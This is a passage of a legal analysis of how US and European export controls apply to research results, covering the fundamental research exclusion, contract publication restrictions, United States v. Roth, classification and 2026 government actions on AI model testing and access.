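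The State Department believes that this approval requirement applies generally. In 2015 it proposed amending the ITAR to say that nobody may put technical data into the public domain without permission from the department, the Defense Department's security review office or another official authorized to give it. It insisted that the requirement was not new. In its view, technical data posted without permission remain controlled, and anyone who knowingly passes them on commits a violation. Under the proposal, the results of fundamental research would not have needed permission.

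The idea of requiring prior approval was so unpopular that thirty people complained about it to the Commerce Department, even though that department's own rule included no such requirement. The State Department did not adopt this proposal either. The present text mentions approval in only one of its items, so an engineer who publishes technical data in an ordinary subscription journal can argue that no permission was necessary. The agency that enforces the rule might disagree, so it is safer to ask first.

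The two sets of rules also differ on teaching. The EAR exclude whatever an academic institution teaches in a catalog course or its associated laboratory, while the ITAR exclude only general principles that schools and universities commonly teach. In 2015 the Commerce Department proposed adopting some of the ITAR's wording. Twenty-seven commenters warned that advanced or novel courses could then become subject to export controls, and the department returned to its own wording.

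### Nuclear technology

The Energy Department's rules, 10 CFR part 810, govern assistance to foreign nuclear programs and transfers of unclassified technology for such things as reactors and uranium enrichment. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* notes that these rules also exclude certain publicly available information and technology. Part 810 excludes the results of fundamental research as well, which it defines in nearly the same words as NSDD-189. The research does not have to take place at a university.

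### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The exemptions are different in Europe, where the EU's dual-use regulation (Regulation 2021/821) and British law both exempt technology that is in the public domain or is "basic scientific research". Both follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about forty countries on controlling conventional arms and dual-use goods.

The exemption for public information is close to the American one. The Bureau of Industry and Security described its 2015 draft definition of "published" as substantially the same as the wording used by Wassenaar and the other multilateral control groups, and it later adopted most of that draft.

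The research exemption covers basic scientific research, which means experimental or theoretical work done principally to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts, and not primarily directed toward a specific practical aim. The exemption depends on the purpose of the work, and a plan to publish is neither necessary nor sufficient. A German physicist doing pure theory can keep the results private and still be exempt, which an American could not do under 734.8. But a German engineer improving a controlled type of laser for a particular use is not doing basic research, even if the team plans to publish everything. Until the paper is published, the engineer may need a license to send the draft abroad. It is less clear whether publishing the paper also requires a license, a question that reached the Dutch courts in a dispute over bird flu research.

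Unpublished software also has less protection in Europe, because the exemption for basic research covers only technology. However, neither the EU nor the UK has a general equivalent of the deemed-export rule, so talking to a foreign colleague in the next office is usually not an export there. Narrower rules on weapons-related assistance may still apply.

AI safety evaluations would probably fail the European research test because their purpose is practical. Developers and governments want to know whether a particular model is dangerous. If an evaluation in London or Paris produced controlled technology, the evaluators would have to rely mainly on the exemption for public information, which would not help them while the work was in progress.

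### Five hard examples

Each row of the table assumes that the information is of a kind the regulations control and that the researchers are free to publish their findings. The ITAR answers are less certain than the EAR ones because they depend heavily on wording that the State Department has tried and failed to revise. The second example comes from a later round of changes, the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022). Universities had asked for a note saying that building a prototype to test a hypothesis is not "development". They feared that the definition of that term would limit the exclusion. The department refused and said that the definition properly covers such work.

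| Situation | Under the EAR | Under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| A company has committed itself to publishing a study. Before it appears, an American author shows the draft to a foreign colleague in the same office. | No license. The exclusion covers company research that the authors are free to publish. | License or exemption needed. The company is not an accredited institution of higher learning. |
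| An American university builds a prototype to test a hypothesis and will publish the design. | The design and software are outside the EAR. The prototype itself is subject to them. | The prototype is controlled if it is a defense article. The findings are probably in the public domain, but design details that the team holds back are controlled. |
| An American professor does the whole project at a partner laboratory in Germany. | The results are outside the EAR. Any controlled technology the professor brought from home is an export. | Probably controlled until publication, because the work did not take place at an American institution. |
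| A manufacturer lends a university confidential design data, and the university publishes findings that do not reveal them. | The findings are outside the EAR. The design data remain subject to them. | Same result. Foreign members of the team need authorization to see the design data. |
| A nonprofit posts its technical findings on an open website without asking the government. | Published, and so outside the EAR, unless an exception such as the one for firearm files applies. | Still controlled in the State Department's view, and the posting may itself be a violation. |

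## How accepting a publication restriction removes the exclusion

The exclusion depends on the researchers' freedom to publish, and one sentence in a research contract can take that freedom away. The exclusion is then lost even if no official has read the results or decided that they are dangerous. If two university laboratories run the same experiment and get the same data, but one has given its sponsor a veto over any paper, only the other laboratory's results are outside the EAR, even if the sponsor has never used the veto.

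Guidance from the University of California describes the main test for the exclusion as the "actual and intended openness of research results". University research fails this test once the university or its researchers accept restrictions on publishing the results, for example at the request of a company funding the work. The worked questions in the 2001 Code of Federal Regulations already included an example of this. A scientist needed no license for an open paper, but the answer would have been different if an employer or sponsor had restricted its publication.

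The rule makes sense if open research is excluded from control because everyone will soon be able to read it. Controlling a draft for the few months before publication would achieve little. That reason no longer applies when a sponsor can keep the results secret.

### Reviews that leave the exclusion intact

Sponsors often have good reasons to read a paper before it is published. Section 734.8(b) (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) allows three kinds of prepublication review without loss of the exclusion.

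One is a review to protect patent rights. An inventor who publishes too early can lose the chance to patent the invention, so a sponsor or a university may hold a paper back while its lawyers file an application. The review must have no other purpose and must cause "no more than a temporary delay". The regulation does not set a number of days. A fixed period of a month or two looks safe, but if the sponsor can postpone the paper until it is happy with its patent position, the delay probably isn't temporary.

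A sponsor may also review the paper to check that it does not accidentally reveal proprietary information the sponsor gave the researchers. The review must be limited to that information. If a chip manufacturer lends a university a confidential circuit layout and the researchers find a flaw in it, the manufacturer may insist that the paper leave out the layout, but it may not use the review to suppress the flaw. If nobody can describe the flaw without revealing the layout, the researchers are not really free to publish that finding, and it would be risky to treat it as excluded.

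The remaining kind of review applies to scientists who work for a federal agency or a federally funded research and development center, a laboratory that an outside organization runs for the government. Their employer may review their papers under "any appropriate system" it has devised. This allowance is much broader than the other two because it does not limit the purpose of the review. It does not cover a university professor with a federal grant, even if the same agency would review the paper.

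Reviews for patents and proprietary information were already normal at universities two decades ago. GAO, Congress's audit office, asked institutions about their policies in its *Survey on Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education*. Of 171 respondents, 92.4 percent let sponsors delay publication in some circumstances, and 1.8 percent never did. Of the 160 institutions asked a follow-up question, 94.4 percent allowed a delay so that the sponsor could check for proprietary information. GAO did not ask whose information it was, so some of these policies may have allowed more than the export regulations do.

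### How the exclusion returns

Results often lose the exclusion only temporarily. Under a note to 734.8(b), results that were under a publication restriction qualify as fundamental research "once all such restrictions have expired or have been removed." If a sponsor has the right to keep a study secret for 18 months, the results are subject to the EAR for those 18 months and are then excluded again. A study may be under more than one restriction, and every one must end before the results qualify. The note doesn't appear to apply retroactively, so a team that sent a draft abroad in the sixth month without a required license has still broken the law.

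Another note covers researchers who voluntarily ask the US government to review a paper before publication. Their research counts as intended for publication when they release it in line with the review "and any resulting controls." A scientist can therefore ask for advice without permanently giving up the exclusion, but one who publishes despite an objection cannot rely on this note.

The longest note covers government-funded research under specific national security controls. It gives three examples of these controls: a government review with the right to refuse publication, a limit on showing unpublished results to non-citizens, and a limit on non-citizens taking part in the research. Results under such controls qualify for the exclusion only after the researchers have satisfied every control and are free to publish.

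Under the same note, a general reference to export control law is not a specific control, and neither is a general reminder that the government may classify the work, so neither removes the exclusion. This helps universities, whose contracts often contain both. A Louisiana Tech University checklist (2019) similarly warns staff about references to export rules only if the references go beyond "a mere statement to comply with the law".

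Earlier regulations were more lenient about government review. In a worked example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an Energy Department grant required the department's clearance before publication. Sending out the paper was still not subject to the EAR, although a scientist who published in violation of the grant might face penalties under other laws. Under the current note, the exclusion applies only if the government's controls are satisfied.

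The ITAR have a similar rule for universities. University research does not count as fundamental if the university or its researchers accept publication restrictions, or if the government funds the work and applies specific controls on access to the results. The ITAR have no note about restrictions that expire, so a team whose restriction has expired has a weaker argument for sharing its results before they are public.

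### Which contract terms end it

The table applies the EAR rules to terms that sponsors propose. The suggested changes are ones a university might request during negotiations.

| Contract term | Effect on the exclusion | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor has 60 days to check a draft for confidential data that it supplied. | Kept | State that the sponsor may remove only its own data. |
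| The sponsor may delay a paper to file a patent application. | Kept if the delay is short | Add a fixed end date. |
| The sponsor may comment on a draft, but the authors may ignore the comments. | Probably kept | State that the comments are not binding. |
| The sponsor must approve any publication. | Lost until the sponsor approves | Replace approval with a review for patents and the sponsor's data. |
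| The sponsor may remove findings that it considers "sensitive". | Lost during the review, and afterward for whatever the sponsor removes | Delete the term, or limit it to data the sponsor supplied. |
| The sponsor may claim the results as trade secrets. | Lost for results that the sponsor may claim | Limit the claim to information the sponsor brought to the project. |
| A federal sponsor bars foreign participants or must approve them. | Lost until the researchers have met the condition and may publish | Ask the agency to drop the term for the university's part of the work. |

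Many sponsors soften an approval clause by promising not to withhold consent unreasonably. This may help the researchers in a dispute, but they still cannot publish until the sponsor agrees, so they are not free to publish "without restriction" as 734.8 requires.

If a sponsor has the right to remove "sensitive" findings, the team can't safely treat any finding as covered by the fundamental research exclusion until the sponsor's review is over. The sponsor may end up striking only one paragraph, but nobody knows which one while the draft is under review.

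It is less clear whether limits on foreign participants remove the exclusion when a company funds the research. The note about non-citizens covers only research funded by the US government, and a rule about who may enter the laboratory does not stop anyone from publishing. But the definition of fundamental research requires that the researchers have accepted no restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons", and that clause does not mention publication. A company that keeps Chinese citizens off a project because it fears espionage has arguably imposed such a restriction. Louisiana Tech University tells its staff that the exclusion "may be lost" in these cases, which seems about right.

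An informal side agreement to restrict publication can remove the exclusion, just as a signed contract can. Suppose a university negotiates a contract with no publication restriction, but the sponsor's chief engineer later emails the professor to ask that the team leave the most valuable result out of the paper, and the professor agrees. Under the regulation, a restriction counts if the researchers have accepted it, even without the university's signature. The University of California likewise refers to restrictions that "the university or its researchers" accept. The result that the professor promised to withhold has probably lost the exclusion. If the professor had replied only that the team would think about it, the exclusion would not have been affected.

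The practical problem is that the university's export control staff may never hear about the promise. They have read the contract, found it clean and told the laboratory that its foreign students can see everything. A confidentiality agreement that a single researcher signs while visiting the sponsor can cause the same trouble. If it covers only what the sponsor tells the visitor, the team's results are unaffected. Some such agreements also define the results of the joint work as confidential, though, and then the researcher is no longer free to publish them. (The agreements that AI companies ask outside evaluators to sign can raise the same issue.)

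### The Defense Department's disclosure clause

The best-known clause of this kind is 252.204-7000 in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Defense Department's own procurement rules. Under the clause, which the department calls *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a contractor may not release any unclassified information about the contract, or about any related program, to anyone outside its organization. There are three exceptions:

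- The contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government, has approved the release in writing.
- The information was already in the public domain.
- The contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research, and it involves no "covered defense information".

A contractor that wants approval must apply at least 10 business days before the planned release and specify the information, the medium and the purpose. The clause sets no deadline for the officer's reply. The contractor must also include a similar requirement in every subcontract, and a subcontractor must send its requests through the main contractor.

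The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) kept the clause when the department reorganized its procurement rules in February 2026. Contracting officers are to use the clause when a contractor will see or produce unclassified information that "may be sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public." The department revised the new rules that July but did not change the clause's text.

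If no exception applies, the clause gives the government the right to refuse publication. The note to 734.8(b) lists this right as its first example of a specific national security control. A university that accepts the clause therefore loses the EAR exclusion until the officer approves the release.

The exception for fundamental research is meant to prevent this. The Department of Defense (2013) amended the clause to cover fundamental research projects, following guidance from the under secretary in charge of acquisition. Even for open academic work, the exception applies only if the department, the contractor and whoever will do the research define the project together, and the officer determines in writing that it is fundamental research. The department says the right time to do this is when the project is added to the contract's statement of work, either before the award or through a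 later modification. A professor who discovers the clause halfway through a project can still ask for a determination, but has no right to one.

The determination can cover a whole contract or only a specified part, which helps when a university is a subcontractor to a large company. For example, an aircraft manufacturer might have a contract to build a new drone and give a university a small subcontract to study turbulence around wings. The officer can find that the turbulence study is fundamental research while leaving the rest of the contract under the clause.

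Covered defense information is the main obstacle. It includes unclassified technical information that has a military or space application and is subject to release controls, along with other unclassified information that the government requires contractors to safeguard. The department may supply it, or the contractor may develop it for the contract. In its *Objectionable Clauses*, the University of Texas at San Antonio treats a project as "Restricted" if it involves any of this information, and the clause makes no exception for small amounts.

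### How often universities meet these terms

Two surveys described in *Troublesome Clauses* (Hardy and McKeown, 2008) give an idea of how often sponsors limit the publication or disclosure of findings, the participation of foreign nationals without the sponsor's approval, or other access to a project or its results. Twenty research universities reported every such term they received in a government award, directly or through a subcontract.

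The earlier survey ran for about six months from the summer of 2003. The AAU/COGR Task Force's *Restrictions on Research Awards* counted 138 instances, of which 105 were proposed publication restrictions, including 47 uses of the DFARS clause. Most of the other 33 were limits on foreign nationals.

COGR and AAU's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008) reports that 96 of the 138 terms originated with the Defense Department, but only 19 came directly from the department. The other 77 reached the universities through companies that held defense contracts. Similarly, 31 of the 47 instances of the DFARS clause arrived in subcontracts from industry. A company that has accepted the clause for its own work has to pass it on and may have little reason to ask the department for an exception on a university's behalf.

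Universities tried to negotiate in nearly every case, often with success, and turned down 15 awards because they couldn't get acceptable terms. But they accepted the DFARS clause or another publication restriction in 29 instances, more than a quarter of the cases where a sponsor asked for one, even though they knew the rules and were tracking these cases. They also accepted limits on foreign nationals in 10 instances. Some explained that the research was worth doing anyway, or that the clause was unlikely to harm their students or faculty.

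The same 20 universities repeated the exercise in the second half of 2007 and found 180 instances. Publication restrictions and limits on foreign nationals were about as common as before. Almost all of the increase came from new types of restriction. Agencies had also begun to put restrictive terms into grants and cooperative agreements as well as contracts. COGR and AAU asked the White House budget office for guidance broad enough to cover newer labels such as "confidential", "proprietary" and "sensitive".

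The surveys counted restrictive terms without reporting how many awards the universities received in total, so they don't show what share of research was affected. The associations also deliberately included several universities with strong engineering programs, which probably do more defense work than most. Both surveys predate the 2013 change to the DFARS clause, which may have made the clause easier to negotiate. The finding that most restrictions came through companies is probably less dated than the totals, because the clause still requires contractors to pass it on.

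### Losing the exclusion does not mean needing a license

COGR and AAU warn that any agreement to restrict publication "destroys the fundamental research exclusion." Foreigners may still be able to work on a project with such an agreement, though researchers sometimes conclude that they can't. Losing the exclusion settles only the first of the two steps, and the results may need no license at the second.

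Suppose a camera company pays an American university to study a new material for infrared detectors, under a contract that requires the company's approval for any publication. One member of the team is a doctoral student from Brazil on a US student visa. The team produces a general computer model of how the material's crystals grow and a detailed recipe for manufacturing a detector.

At step one, the university asks whether the results are subject to the EAR. Neither the model nor the recipe qualifies for the exclusion, because the company can block publication. Nobody has published them and no other exclusion applies, so both are subject to the EAR.

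At step two, the university classifies each result separately. If no entry on the Commerce Control List describes the model, it is EAR99, and the student can see it without a license because she has no connection to a listed organization and no prohibited use in mind. But suppose an entry controls the recipe for national security reasons, and the country chart has an "X" for Brazil. Her colleagues then need a license before they show it to her, unless a license exception applies.

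The answer depends on the student as well as the recipe. If the chart had no "X" for Canada, a Canadian student with no other red flags could see the recipe freely. A Brazilian with a green card could see it too, because a lawful permanent resident is not a foreign person under these rules.

The university can now either apply for a license or let the student work on the model while keeping the recipe from her. Keeping it from her is hard in a small laboratory, where people share notebooks and talk over lunch. It is also unclear how to treat the student's own discoveries. If she worked something out herself, nobody released technology to her, but a result she reached with an American colleague is harder to divide.

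In June the company approves a paper that contains both the model and the recipe, and drops any claim to keep them secret. Under the note about expired restrictions, both now qualify for the exclusion, and the student can read the full draft before the journal prints it. If the company approves the model but withholds the recipe, the recipe remains subject to the EAR and she still must not access it.

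None of this analysis would have been needed if the university had persuaded the company to accept a 60-day review for the company's confidential data, because both results would have fallen outside the EAR at step one. Negotiating the contract usually takes much less work than classifying every result, especially since a project can start producing controlled results without anyone noticing.

### United States v. Roth

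The recipe in this example falls under the EAR, where many results need no license, but the ITAR requires a license for nearly all technical data. John Reece Roth, an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for sharing such data with two graduate students and taking some to China. Judge Boyce Martin set out the facts for the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011).

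Roth was a plasma expert and a minority owner of Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a company in Knoxville. In 2004 the company won an Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators, devices for controlling the flight of small military drones. Roth consulted on the project. The Air Force marked some of the technical reports for the project's second phase as export-controlled, and Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that the work was export-controlled. The contract and subcontract also incorporated regulations that barred foreign nationals from the project.

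Roth nevertheless proposed to employ Xin Dai, a Chinese graduate student. The company objected, so Roth and his colleagues agreed that an American student would handle the controlled data while Dai worked separately at the university. But Dai later gained access to the project's weekly reports. Sirous Nourgostar, an Iranian student whom Roth wanted as Dai's replacement, had access to a test device built for the project.

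The university's export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, told Roth that the data were controlled and warned him not to take anything from the second phase on an upcoming trip to China. Roth went in May 2006 with a printed weekly report, other project reports on a flash drive, and a laptop containing a separate weapons research proposal. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip. Roth also had Dai send him, through a Chinese professor's email address, a paper containing project data.

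In 2008 a jury convicted Roth on all 17 counts: 15 for unlicensed exports, one for conspiracy and one for wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

Before the trip, Roth had told Witherspoon that the subject of the research was in the public domain. He had published on plasma and airflow, but those papers did not make the project's later, unpublished data public. On appeal he argued that the data were not technical data for a military item, because the project would test the actuators on a commercial aircraft before anyone put them on a military one. Martin rejected this argument. The ITAR definition covers information required for design and development as well as production, so it applies to every stage of a military project, and this project's final goal was a military drone.

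The court also had to decide what it means to break the law "willfully", as criminal liability requires. Roth argued that the government should have to prove he knew the items were on the United States Munitions List, the ITAR's list of controlled defense articles. The court held that it was enough for him to know that his conduct was unlawful. It upheld all the convictions in January 2011 and, according to FindLaw's *US v. Roth* (2011), also approved the trial judge's refusal to instruct the jury separately on ignorance of the law.

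People often cite the case as a warning to professors with foreign students. It is a fair warning about military contracts but weak evidence about the fundamental research exclusion, because the appeal was not decided on whether Roth had been free to publish. He would have found it very hard to claim the exclusion, because the work was for a private company's military contract and he had accepted restrictions on it in writing. The jury also had to find that Roth knew he was breaking the law, and both his business partner and his university had warned him, so the case doesn't show that an honest mistake leads to prison.

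### Penalties

Both sets of rules now carry the same maximum criminal penalty of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each willful violation. Each unlawful release can be a separate violation, as Roth's 15 export counts show.

Civil penalties don't require proof that anyone acted willfully, so they are the more realistic risk for a university that has misread a contract. After the 2025 inflation adjustments, the maximum for each violation was $374,474 under the EAR and $1,271,078 under the ITAR, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. The agencies can also bar an organization from exporting. An organization that promptly reports its own mistake can usually expect a much smaller penalty, and often no fine.

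## Other ways the US government can control research results

A research team that refuses every publication restriction and retains the fundamental research exclusion may still have to keep its results secret. The exclusion only takes information outside the EAR, so secrecy rules with a different legal basis still apply. The government can also tighten the export rules, either for everyone by adding an entry to the Commerce Control List or for one company by sending it a letter.

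| Route | Who can impose it | Does it reach privately produced information? | Does the exclusion protect the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | An official with classification authority | Only if someone produced it for the government, or the government owns or controls it | No |
| Restricted Data | Congress, by statute. The Energy Department decides what the statute covers. | Yes, on the government's reading | No |
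| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | Any federal agency, for categories that a law, regulation or government-wide policy covers | Only if someone produces or holds it for the government | No, and accepting the controls can end the exclusion |
| New control list entry | BIS, normally with other departments | Yes | Yes |
| Is-informed letter | BIS, for the company that receives it | Yes | Yes in principle |

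### Classification

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, sets the rules for the classification that NSDD-189 relies on. An official with the authority to classify may mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much harm its disclosure could do. The official must be able to describe the harm, and the information must fall into one of the order's categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security.

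The most important limit for private researchers is that the government may classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. Suppose a startup writes its own hacking tests, runs them on a commercial AI model and finds that the model can break into a bank's network. Officials cannot classify the startup's report under the order, however alarming the finding, but they could if the startup had done the work under a contract with an intelligence agency.

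The government's rules for contractors with security clearances set a similar limit. A contractor's independent research can be classified only if it incorporates classified information the contractor has already received, or if the government acquires a proprietary interest in it.

Officials can still ask the startup not to publish, and a company that hopes for government contracts may well agree. It would then probably lose the exclusion for whatever it withheld.

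The order has its own rule on research, but it is much narrower than the exclusion. It bars officials from classifying basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security." It does not cover applied research, and the officials who want to classify something also judge whether it relates to national security. A test of whether a model can write attack software is applied work with an obvious link to national security, so the rule would not protect a university team that ran such a test with federal money, even if the team planned to publish everything.

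### A classified benchmark for hacking ability

President Trump ordered a new use of classification on June 2, 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires the government to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The Treasury shares the job with the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and cybersecurity agency, and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

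The benchmark will help the NSA's director decide, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorize a mandatory license for developing or releasing models.

The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not define that phrase, so a developer may never see the government's assessment of its own model. Although the rest of the system is voluntary, a developer cannot opt out of the assessment (Breaking Defense, 2026).

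The government has good reasons to keep some evaluation details secret. Hacking tests may use software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing the tasks would let developers train their models on the answers. These reasons are weaker for a summary score, because an attacker could learn little from it beyond which model to try.

The agencies can classify these results because they produce them. The order does not extend the classification to tests that a developer or a university runs independently. If the NSA gives a model a secret score and a university team then tests the same model on a public benchmark, the team can publish its own score, even if the two agree. Publishing is harder for an evaluator with a clearance who has seen the secret tasks, because an independent report might reveal some of those tasks.

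The public also cannot see the rules for the voluntary part of the system. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the administration had finished the framework in August but had not released it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

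### What CAISI has published since June 2026

An agency can keep an unclassified test result from the public by declining to publish it. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, to do this. Gizmodo, summarizing the Journal's reporting, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials.

At the end of the month, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser about the reports. He asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

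On November 8, the Associated Press reported that the center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "has stopped publishing its research" (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which worried critics who want its findings to be independent.

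But the center has continued to publish. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has released at least these items since the reported instruction:

- July 17: an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).
- July 23: a joint assessment with the UK AI Security Institute of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). NIST updated it on August 12.
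- September 17: an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, cite alongside Anthropic's own tests.
- November 24: draft guidance on measuring how much a model increases what its users can do, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments are open until February 22, 2027.

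The Kimi K3 report contains technical detail. On a test of writing working attacks against known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities.

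The AP's statement is therefore too broad, but a narrower version is accurate. Since June, all the model assessments NIST lists have been of Chinese models, with American models used for comparison. In 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The reported instruction may not fully explain why CAISI's list includes no recent government report devoted to a leading American model. CAISI was already concentrating on Chinese models and had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Results are also easier to publish for a model that anyone can download than for an unreleased American model whose developer has shared confidential details.

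### Restricted Data and nuclear tests

The limit on classifying private work does not apply to nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material they need, and on using that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Information in the category is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it, so people often call it "born secret".

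The definition does not mention who produced the data. The Energy Department, which administers the category, reads the definition as covering private work. In 2001, the department classified privately generated information about an Australian company's laser process for enriching uranium. A dispute over a magazine article on bomb design raised the separate question of whether the Constitution allows the government to enforce such a classification against someone who has never had access to official secrets.

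Neither the fundamental research exclusion nor a plan to publish is a defense for disclosing Restricted Data. The Energy Department's part 810 rules have a separate exclusion for fundamental research, but it does not apply because those rules cover only unclassified technology. Someone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States can go to prison for life.

This creates a problem for AI testers. Suppose an evaluator without a clearance asks a model how to shape part of a nuclear weapon, and the model works out a correct answer from public physics papers. Under the government's interpretation, the transcript could be Restricted Data as soon as the model produces it. The evaluator probably can't tell whether the answer is right, and experts who could check it are not allowed to share their conclusions. Even pointing out an error could reveal classified information.

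AI developers have mostly dealt with this by leaving the testing to the government. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In its May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it ran no nuclear evaluations of its own and did not publish NNSA's results. To protect sensitive nuclear information, NNSA gave the company only high-level measurements and guidance. The same report describes Anthropic's biological tests at length.

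Some related results can still be public. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and NNSA had built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's homework questions. The classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests. Anthropic and NNSA could presumably release that figure because it measures how well a safeguard works and contains no information about weapons.

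### Controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a much milder category. President Obama created the system in 2010 to replace the various labels, such as "sensitive but unclassified", that agencies had made up. An agency may treat information as CUI only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits it to protect that kind of information. The National Archives keeps the official list of categories, which includes export-controlled information and companies' confidential business information.

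CUI covers information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses. It does not cover a company's own records that never came from the government and that the company does not hold for it. If a developer gives CAISI a confidential description of an unreleased model, CAISI's copy may be CUI, but the developer's copy is not.

Rules on controlled unclassified information (CUI) usually reach researchers through a contract. An evaluator working for an agency may have to keep test data on approved computers, share the data only with certain people and get permission before publishing. The exclusion doesn't remove these duties. If the contract lets the government refuse publication, it also suspends the exclusion, as the Defense Department's disclosure clause does.

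The Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) system is hard to reconcile with NSDD-189. The directive allows restrictions on unclassified fundamental research only where a statute provides for them, but a CUI category can depend on a regulation or policy instead. A university asked to withhold such research because of a regulation or policy could cite the directive, but it would do best to raise the point before signing the research agreement.

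### New entries on the control list

BIS can add a technology to the Commerce Control List, which imposes new license requirements on items that were previously EAR99. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the government identifies "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and decides how to control them. Several departments take part, and BIS normally invites public comment.

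The bureau can also act faster by using a temporary category, 0Y521, for items it has not yet added to the list. In January 2020, it used this category for software that trains a neural network to recognize objects in satellite and aerial images. Exporters then needed a license to send the software to any country except Canada. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that the bureau could use the category again for AI models, once officials have decided which technical features concern them.

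A new entry applies to private and government work alike, but it affects only whether a license is needed, and results covered by the fundamental research exclusion never need one. To control those results, the bureau would have to amend the exclusion.

The most ambitious AI entry on the control list so far covers model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. BIS created it in the AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule controlled the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, except weights that developers had published. It did not control reports about how those models behaved.

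The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded that month, but the announcement alone would not remove an entry from the regulations, and Mayer Brown was still describing a policy of non-enforcement on June 30, 2026. The control on weights therefore appears to have remained in the regulations, unenforced, until at least mid-2026. A developer faces little risk from it for now, but the department could in principle decide to enforce it.

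### Is-informed letters

An is-informed letter is a notice from BIS telling a particular company that it needs a license for a specified export, even if it didn't need one before. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter or ask for comments first. According to Just Security, BIS has regularly used such letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before imposing a similar rule on everyone.

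Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the bureau can also send such letters without the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary license applications (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the same hearing that private letters were replacing transparent rules that apply equally to everyone.

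Most of these letters can cover only items that are subject to the EAR, so a researcher whose results qualify for the exclusion has a good argument that such a letter doesn't apply to them. BIS can also require a license for Americans' support of certain foreign weapons programs or military intelligence services, even if no controlled item changes hands. Openly publishing a paper is unlikely to count as such support, but advising one of those services on how to use the paper might.

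A letter is difficult to challenge in court because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people ordinarily use to sue federal agencies. A challenger generally has to show that the government violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the power Congress gave it.

### The order against Anthropic's models

BIS first used an is-informed letter to control access to an AI model on June 12, 2026. The letter to Anthropic, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to the company's newest and most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

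Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and they had no contractual remedy (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

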